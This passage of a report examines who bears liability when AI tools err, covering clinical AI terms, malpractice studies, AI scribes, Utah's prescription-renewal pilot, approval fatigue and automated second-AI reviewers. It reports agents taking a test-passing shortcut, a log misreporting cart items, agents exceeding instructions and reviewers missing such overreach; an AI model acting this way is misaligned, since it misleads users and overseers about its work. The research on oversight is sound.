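### ChatGPT for Healthcare

OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of its assistant, to hospitals and other health organisations. In its service terms, OpenAI tells users to "always verify the information provided" and to exercise independent professional judgment about each patient, "without relying primarily or solely on the output". It also forbids using the product to analyse medical images, heart traces or genetic sequences.

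These instructions closely follow the FDA's first and fourth criteria. The ban covers the kinds of data that would make the software a device, and "relying primarily" is nearly the wording of the Cures Act. The clause assigns a duty to the clinician, but it would also help OpenAI argue that the product is not a device and so falls outside the FDA's device rules. OpenAI does not give its reasons for the clause.

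"Always" is stricter than the rule for dots, whose users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task". A doctor who asks ChatGPT for Healthcare to shorten a letter has the same written duty to verify as one who asks about a drug interaction. OpenAI does not explain how to verify an answer. It also states in a separate section that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions. That is hard to reconcile with telling doctors how to use one of those services when making decisions about patients.

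Erin Silvertooth, a psychiatrist who spent two years on expert panels for the Texas Medical Board, thinks clinicians should read each disclaimer in the software's terms as a job for them (*Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, 2026). "Output may contain errors", for instance, means that the clinician has to find the errors. In her experience, reviewers ask what the doctor knew and recorded and what a prudent doctor would have done, but never what the terms said. She argues that a doctor needs a framework, the records, enough time and the authority to disagree to do a real review, and that one who has to sign a finished note without these still has "a reviewer's liability".

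### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that care below the professional standard caused an injury. American law has no general rule for advice from AI, so the usual standard applies. The table adapts *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019), which works out the consequences.

| AI recommends | The advice is | Doctor who follows it | Doctor who rejects it |
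|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | Right | No injury, so not liable | Probably liable |
| Standard treatment | Wrong for this patient | Injury, but probably not liable | No injury, so not liable |
| Unusual treatment | Right | No injury, so not liable | Injury, but probably not liable |
| Unusual treatment | Wrong | Probably liable | No injury, so not liable |

A doctor who always gives the standard treatment is safe from liability whether or not the AI is right. Suppose an AI recommends twice the usual dose of a drug. The doctor risks a lawsuit by following the advice if it turns out to be wrong, but risks little by ignoring it, even if it is right. The law therefore gives doctors a reason to use AI to confirm what they already planned, even if the AI would sometimes do better.

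The standard of care can change. If most competent doctors come to consult a particular tool, failing to consult it could become negligent. Silvertooth thinks the standard for a prudent psychiatrist already covers how she oversees the AI in her practice.

Juries may not follow these rules exactly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge a doctor more favourably for rejecting the advice.

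### Mock jurors and missed scans

Radiologists have a particular problem because an AI that marks suspicious areas on a scan leaves a record of what it marked. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects blame. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, some that an AI had also found nothing, and some that an AI had flagged the abnormality. The table gives the approximate share who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

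| Case | No AI | AI also missed it | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. An AI that caught the abnormality made the radiologist look worse, but an AI that also missed it gave little or no protection compared with using no AI.

This could push radiologists to act on every flag, including false ones, and send healthy patients for more tests. Telling participants the AI's error rate reduced blame on the radiologist in some versions. When they learned that half of its flags were false alarms, the share blaming the radiologist for the missed brain bleed fell from about 73% to 49%. The effect was smaller in the cancer case. A radiologist who dismisses a flag would therefore be wise to record why, as the FSMB recommends, and a hospital should know its tool's false alarm rate.

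The order of work also affects how people assign blame. In a 2026 experiment by the same group, participants judged a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. About 75% blamed the radiologist when the scan was read once, with the AI's result already available, compared with about 53% when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. But reading every scan twice takes more time, and hospitals may have bought the AI to save time.

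These participants read short summaries online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, so the percentages don't predict how often radiologists would lose.

### Do clinicians catch the errors?

The duty to exercise independent judgment assumes that a trained clinician will notice bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

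The doctors given error-free advice averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 14 percentage points. The training did not prevent this harm, and without an untrained group, the trial cannot show whether training reduced it. The doctors also had no real patients to examine, which might have helped them catch some of the errors.

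The same research group found a large benefit in another randomised trial, where nobody had tampered with the AI's advice. Among about 60 Pakistani doctors with similar training, those who used GPT-4o alongside their normal resources scored about 71%, compared with 43% for those without it. Doctors can do much better on average with an AI and still fail to notice when it is wrong.

Doctors may still benefit from AI when asked to form their own view first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to use an AI system before or after forming their own view of a case. Accuracy was 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first and 82% for those who saw it second, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The difference between the two groups was small, and clinicians who form a view first have something to compare the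 AI's answer with.

Another approach is to have the AI check the clinician. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used an OpenAI model that read the clinician's notes during a visit and flagged possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study OpenAI helped run, compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in total. Independent doctors reviewing a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study found no significant difference in whether patients felt better.

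In that arrangement, the clinician makes the first decision and the software looks for errors in it. If the software misses something, the patient is no worse off than without it, as long as the clinician does not rely on it. But clinicians may soon come to depend on it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When working without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel, and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the fall. But if the skill does fade, doctors become less able to do the checking that their regulators require.

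### Notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note, which the clinician must read and correct. The clinician is well placed to do this because they were in the room. A doctor may remember that the patient takes no blood thinners, whereas a lawyer needs a database to find out whether a case exists. The doctor's memory is less reliable at the end of a day with 25 patients.

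In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians examined nearly 13,000 sentences from AI-generated notes and found that about 1.5% contained something invented. If these inventions were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. The clinicians rated 44% of the inventions as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or care if left uncorrected. The notes also left out about 3.5% of what they should have included. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes an AI scribe.

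Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. Silvertooth gives the example of a scribe that leaves out a patient's passive suicidal thoughts, meaning a wish to be dead without a plan to act on it. The note would read well, and the next clinician would have no reason to ask about them.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts. The researchers had put errors into four of the drafts. Only one doctor dealt with all four, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. California's law would have let a real clinic send those messages without an AI label, because a doctor had reviewed them.

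Scribes help some clinicians. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. A 10% saving on a five-minute note is 30 seconds, so a doctor who spent an extra 30 seconds checking it would save no time. Some may still prefer a scribe because it lets them look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

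### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, an AI from a company called Doctronic has processed requests to renew existing prescriptions in Utah, work that clinicians normally do. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

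The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for an AI system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system looks up the patient's pharmacy records, asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and no controlled substances, and it cannot start or change a treatment. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a doubtful renewal back to a doctor.

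The doctors' checking is meant to shrink in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What Doctronic's doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Doctronic's founders have described looser and stricter versions of the agreement's review requirements. According to Fortune (2026), doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then a random 10%. That would be more review than the agreement requires in the first phase and less in the second.

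The phases move the duty from a doctor who approves each prescription to a company that must keep its system reliable. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month in phase 3 and 10 are wrong. Doctors who review a random 5–10% would typically see at most one of those errors. Like Garfield AI's solicitors, they are more likely to notice a fault that affects many patients than a single mistake, and by the time they notice an error, the patient may have taken the drug.

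#### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Each renewal still needs a named prescriber. Utah agreed not to take action under its professional conduct rules against a doctor who only lends their name to the AI's renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, by contrast, the head of a practice group was punished for letting his name appear on motions he had not verified. Utah's approach is fairer than holding doctors responsible for prescriptions they never saw, provided someone else takes on that responsibility.

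Under the agreement, Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and injured patients keep their right to sue it. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) found that the company's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot, because the AI was in effect exercising clinical judgment.

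Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI, a policy Fortune describes as unique. The insurance can pay an injured patient, but someone still has to show that Doctronic is liable. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. She said the courts have not decided, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

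#### The results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, all from phase 1. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of these and wanted more information about the other six, which went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The AI declined to renew the remaining 28, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them.

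The 97% figure is generous because a renewal needed approval from only one of two doctors. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, although the state has begun an independent review. The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have had no way to know about it.

Critics also object that the AI works without patients' full medical records. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not that their kidneys have worsened or that a specialist told them to stop taking a drug. The Utah office accepted that this matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage, rather than require, patients to share their full records, because many have no regular doctor and because busy clinics and pharmacists also renew prescriptions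 on limited information.

The office proposed that clinicians keep more of the checking for drugs where an error could do more harm. It wanted flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, taken off the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would go to a doctor. They would also need to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current lab results on file. The AI could still renew a blood thinner if the answers raised no concern, but doctors would check on that patient more often than on someone taking an allergy tablet.

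The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the state to suspend the programme immediately. In an April letter, it complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that patients might stay on outdated treatments for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, which answers the objection only for phase 1. The American College of Physicians, in a letter from Carney and Tipton, opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe and effective. The pilot was still in phase 1 in August, seven months after it began, so its results do not show what happens when doctors no longer check most renewals.

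*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state also allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review by doctors. A renewal rests on a clinician's earlier decision that the patient needed the drug, but the AI makes that decision for a first prescription, so the reviewing doctor has to check the diagnosis as well as the drug.

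## Can users catch an agent's errors?

Lawyers and clinicians train for years in the fields where they check an AI's work, and they still miss errors. The terms of service for consumer agents make anyone with a subscription responsible for similar checks. Research on automation suggests that even careful users will struggle to catch errors, and that this can get harder as the AI makes fewer of them.

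### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to monitor automated systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. A company automates a job because a machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to make sure the machine does it properly. The operator spends the day watching a process that rarely goes wrong. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

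The operator also gets out of practice. Operators learn what normal readings look like and how to correct problems by running a plant by hand. If they only watch, they lose that skill, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. Similarly, a householder who has not opened a bill for a year may no longer know what a month's electricity usually costs.

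Bainbridge wrote about trained operators, but Wang and colleagues think ordinary users of AI agents now face the same problem. One of their cases is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes. He had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings, and the car drove under a lorry crossing the road.

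*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people check a coding agent's work. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six small tasks each. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that caused an automatic test to fail in two, and made a "silent" error that passed the test in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

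Participants easily spotted the errors that failed a test, but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors, which failed no test. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A user's confidence therefore doesn't reliably show whether they have checked enough.

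Beginner programmers caught 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who has paid household bills for 20 years may therefore be a better checker than someone who has used agents every day for a year, as long as they stay practised enough to recognise an odd bill. One person in the researchers' earlier interviews said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. The fall in detection among Polish endoscopists also suggests that relying on AI can weaken skills, but neither proves that agents make their users less skilled.

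The experiment also suggests that attention fades quickly. When a silent error came straight after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how difficult the tasks were.

### Four conditions and one fruit fly

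*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, published by the American research institute Data & Society in July 2026, reports on fieldwork among people whose job is to find agents' mistakes. They are biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory, who test how well agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, perform ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh conclude that a person needs four things to oversee an agent. The table applies them to the plumber's second invoice.

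| Condition | What the user needs | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To understand what the agent can do and how it is likely to fail | Knowing that the agent may take a new invoice number for a new bill |
| Observation | To see and understand the agent's steps as well as its result | Seeing both invoices together |
| Control | To limit what the agent may do | Requiring approval for a second payment to the same firm in a month |
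| Intervention | To step in and fix a problem in time | Cancelling the payment before the money goes |

Intervention depends on the other three, since a stop button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that companies nevertheless concentrate on intervention and, to some extent, control. Adding an approval card is easier than giving users a clear account of what the agent has done.

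One laboratory failure shows why observation matters. The team asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have calculated each fly's average speed, then averaged those speeds across the group. Instead, it used the data from a single fly to represent all of them.

That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted range for the team's test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. Their lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could have given a wrong answer with a different fly.

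A household agent could make a similar mistake. If asked to find the cheapest internet contract, it might check one comparison site and report the best price there. The contract and its price would look reasonable to the householder, and it might even be the cheapest this month. The householder would have to read the record of the agent's steps to learn that it had not looked anywhere else.

One laboratory's experience cannot show how often agents take such shortcuts. But the researchers there had more expertise, time and reason to check the agent's result than most users do, and they still believed it at first.

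### Too much to read, and records that may be wrong

Checking an agent's steps can take more time than the task is worth. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to produce an answer of two names. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them, which is probably longer than it would take to find the answer using a map and a list of presidents' birthplaces.

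Users are also giving agents longer jobs. The Next Web, citing figures from OpenAI, which sells Codex, reports that requests for Codex tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, while the number of active users rose fivefold. An agent can do such a job overnight, but its user can't read the results any faster than before.

A summary is quicker to read but may be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company tried an agent that works in a web browser. One of them asked it to put a pizza, garlic puffs and fries in an online shopping cart. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the user believed it, but the cart contained only two. The user could have seen this in the browser, which was in the next panel of the same screen.

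The researchers then designed a better display, which listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people who tried it found errors faster, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one using the original display. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence suggests that a clearer display can also make users trust wrong answers more.

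*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners and found that 63% doubted that agents were taking the actions they reported. Yet 67% used the agent's logs or its account of its reasoning to review its work. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's explanation of its reasoning can be incomplete or false in ways that are hard to detect. In the same survey, 74% looked at the changes themselves, which is a better check. For a payment, the bank statement is better evidence than the agent's message that it has paid.

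### What went wrong in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in past failures. They began with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents and searched them for names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between an agent and the people dealing with it.

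Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, and the team grouped these into 12 kinds of failure. The two then classified all 695 incidents. They also labeled each incident as low autonomy if a person had taken part in each of the system's contributions, or high autonomy if the system had worked alone between points of human involvement. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots and smart speakers, and 453 of the incidents had low autonomy.

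| Stage | Failure | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 25 |
| During the work | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| During the work | The user cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| During the work | The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
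| During the work | The agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| After an error | Nobody notices the error before it affects people or later work | 152 | 38 |
| After an error | Someone can see the error but has no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| After an error | Someone tries to stop the agent or bring in a person, without success | 42 | 17 |
| After an error | Those affected cannot undo or correct the damage | 42 | 20 |
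| Over time | The agent drifts away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| Over time | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| Over time | The user becomes too dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |

An incident can appear in several rows, and press coverage affects all the counts. A spot check of records outside the candidate list suggested that the search had missed some relevant incidents, though they all fit the existing twelve categories.

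All 12 failures occurred with both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that reducing an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure but may not prevent it. A failure that would produce a wrong answer from a chatbot leads an agent to take an action that the user has to undo, if they can.

A user's ability to catch or correct an agent's errors depends on how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether one of those points comes before the step that matters, and whether anyone can reverse the result. These are features of the deployment set-up, and a more capable model does not change them by itself. For example, an agent from the software company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. The publishing process did not catch the fault, and more than 170 apps went out with it. One exposed the records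 of nearly 19,000 users. A test with one authorized visitor and one unauthorized visitor would probably have caught the fault, whichever model had written the code.

The conclusion about set-up is convincing for cases like this, but it comes from comparing different products in different situations. Nobody ran the same agent under two set-ups and counted the failures. News reports also often leave out what the user could see on the screen.

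### How often users approve, automate and interrupt

Claude Code asked its users for approval many times a day, and they approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

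Many users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports more than 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

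One explanation is that experienced users replace approval with supervision, letting the agent run and stepping in when they see a problem. Another is that Claude Code required approval for every action by default, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the Anthropic study, notes that some users may have changed that setting to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. An interruption also does not prove that the user caught an error, since they may have changed their mind about what they wanted.

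In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents while the agents were working. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. However, 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so even people who skim may slow down for riskier actions.

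#### Why a high approval rate proves little

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose that two requests in every 100 are wrong. A perfect checker would approve 98 of them, someone who caught one of the two errors would approve 99, and someone who read nothing would approve all 100.

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and needs permission to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second AI reviews those requests instead of the user. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 out of 10,000 actions needed review, and the second AI approved 713 of them, or 99%. Boredom cannot explain this high approval rate, because the second AI does not get bored.

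Claude Code's users also object when they have something to decide. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, rather than because it contained a mistake.

#### Tests with planted errors

To find out whether people check an agent's requests, researchers need to know which requests are wrong. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

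This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, though the 13.6% figure may not apply to people at work. The testers were not using their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making automatic review the default, so it has an interest in showing that people check badly.

A test closer to household use had a better result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited Americans who did not work in the software industry to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, including emails, purchases and a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 60% of these on average. They took 142 seconds over all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

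About 65% of participants refused to let the agent read private messages, but only 12% stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Some might have welcomed that call, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake. The requests also described each action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous computer command. A session of 18 requests is probably too short to cause much fatigue.

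Yan let another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the people who approved every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the agent asked about. Both groups reported a strong sense of control. A provider therefore cannot treat users' sense of control as evidence that its controls work.

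### Five hours of checking

Suppose the household agent takes 200 actions a month and gets four (2%) of them wrong. The householder spends 90 seconds checking each action, including looking through past payments when needed, and catches 70% of the errors.

Checking then takes 200 × 90 seconds, or five hours a month. The householder catches 2.8 errors on average and misses 1.2, or about 14 a year. Each error caught takes an hour and 47 minutes of checking. That may be worthwhile for a $240 double payment, but not for the wrong brand of coffee.

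The table changes only the agent's error rate.

| Actions that are wrong | Errors a month | Caught | Missed | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 14 | 6 | 21 minutes |
| 2% | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | About 36 hours |

The householder spends five hours a month checking in every row, because they cannot know in advance which actions are wrong. As the agent improves, they miss fewer errors, but each hour of checking also catches fewer. At an error rate of 0.1%, they would check for about seven months to catch one mistake. Most people would stop long before that, and might be right to if the mistakes were small.

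The calculation also assumes that the householder stays equally alert. If errors fell from 2% to 0.5% and the householder, seeing so few, caught only 30% of them, they would miss 0.7 a month instead of 1.2. The agent's errors would fall by three quarters, but the number the householder missed would fall by less than half. This is Bainbridge's problem, in which some of the benefit of a better machine is lost because the person watching it gets worse at catching errors.

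A faster check would help if the error were obvious. Yan's participants took eight seconds, and at that pace 200 checks would take about 26 minutes. But they could see from the request itself that the agent was trying to buy a lounge pass nobody had asked for. The request to pay the plumber again looks normal, so eight seconds would rarely be enough.

The householder could also check only the actions that matter most. If 30 of the 200 are bookings or payments above a certain sum, checking those would take 45 minutes. If those 30 contain half of the errors, the householder would catch 1.4 errors and miss 2.6, but most of the missed errors would be cheap ones, such as the coffee. This would save more than four hours compared with checking all 200, but the householder might miss a small action with serious consequences, such as a message that offends the landlord.

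### When checking is cheap

The five-hour figure is for a householder who examines every action without help. Good tools can greatly reduce that time, and some results are easy to check even without them.

Finding a hotel with a free room, a pool and a reasonable price takes a while, but checking whether the booking is for June or July takes only a few seconds. Many household tasks are similarly easy to check because the confirmation shows the date, price or address. Checking is harder when the user has asked for *all* of something, or for the cheapest, because finding what the agent missed means repeating the search, as with legal research. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, users and the agent together got one of nine attempts wrong when adding a pizza to a cart, and five of 10 wrong when collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe site.

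A well-chosen test can make even technical work quick to check. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, one task was to classify each moment of a fly's leg movement as standing or swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a simple graph of the two front legs. A walking fly alternates its front legs, so the two lines should rise and fall at opposite times. If they did not, he knew straight away that something had gone wrong.

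But a quick test can miss errors it was not designed to catch. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The graph would still look right, but each label would be on the wrong frame. The silent errors in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also passed their tests. However, participants caught 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Regular feedback like this might help household users too.

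Previews help because users see them before the agent does any work and can check them against something they already know. A family that wanted a weekend in June can reject a plan to look for hotels in July, without approving each search. A preview does not help users catch mistakes the agent makes later, such as selecting the wrong weekend on the booking site after planning for the right one.

Being able to undo an agent's actions gives the user more time to catch errors. Programmers can restore code that an agent has damaged by using Git, which keeps earlier versions of their files. They can also keep backups or confine the agent to a sandbox. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. A household agent could similarly move emails to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting them, or book refundable rooms. The user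 would still have to notice the mistake in time, and couldn't undo some actions, such as sending a message that the babysitter has already read.

A second AI can do the most to reduce how much users have to check. In the test where people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic found that its automatic reviewer blocked 89%. People refused only six commands that the reviewer would have allowed, so having both check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the OpenAI example, the second AI handled 717 of the 720 requests and left three for the user.

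These results come from companies that sell the products. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation. In Anthropic's March tests, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. It usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic said that switching to automatic review could make things worse for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

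Suppose a second AI flags 80% of the errors made by the household's agent and wrongly flags 1% of its correct actions. With an error rate of 2%, the householder would have about five flagged actions to check each month, which would take eight minutes. If they still recognised 70% of the errors they checked, about 1.8 errors a month would go unnoticed, compared with 1.2 if they spent five hours checking every action. Most people would accept the extra missed errors to save that time, especially if the flag explained what looked wrong.

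The second AI also could not tell whether the plumber came once or twice, but it could ask the householder before the agent paid the second invoice.

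## Who should carry the duty when the user cannot?

If users often can't catch an agent's errors, making them responsible may prevent little harm and mainly determine who takes the blame. The deployer or the provider could carry more of the duty instead, but neither knows everything the user knows.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people can serve a similar purpose in automated systems. When a system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame, even if they had little control over what it did, and this protects the technology's reputation.

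One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that showed the water level in the reactor directly, so the operators judged it by the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's designers had left out the gauge, and its managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

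Elish does not claim that the people in these cases did nothing wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because that software was driving. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

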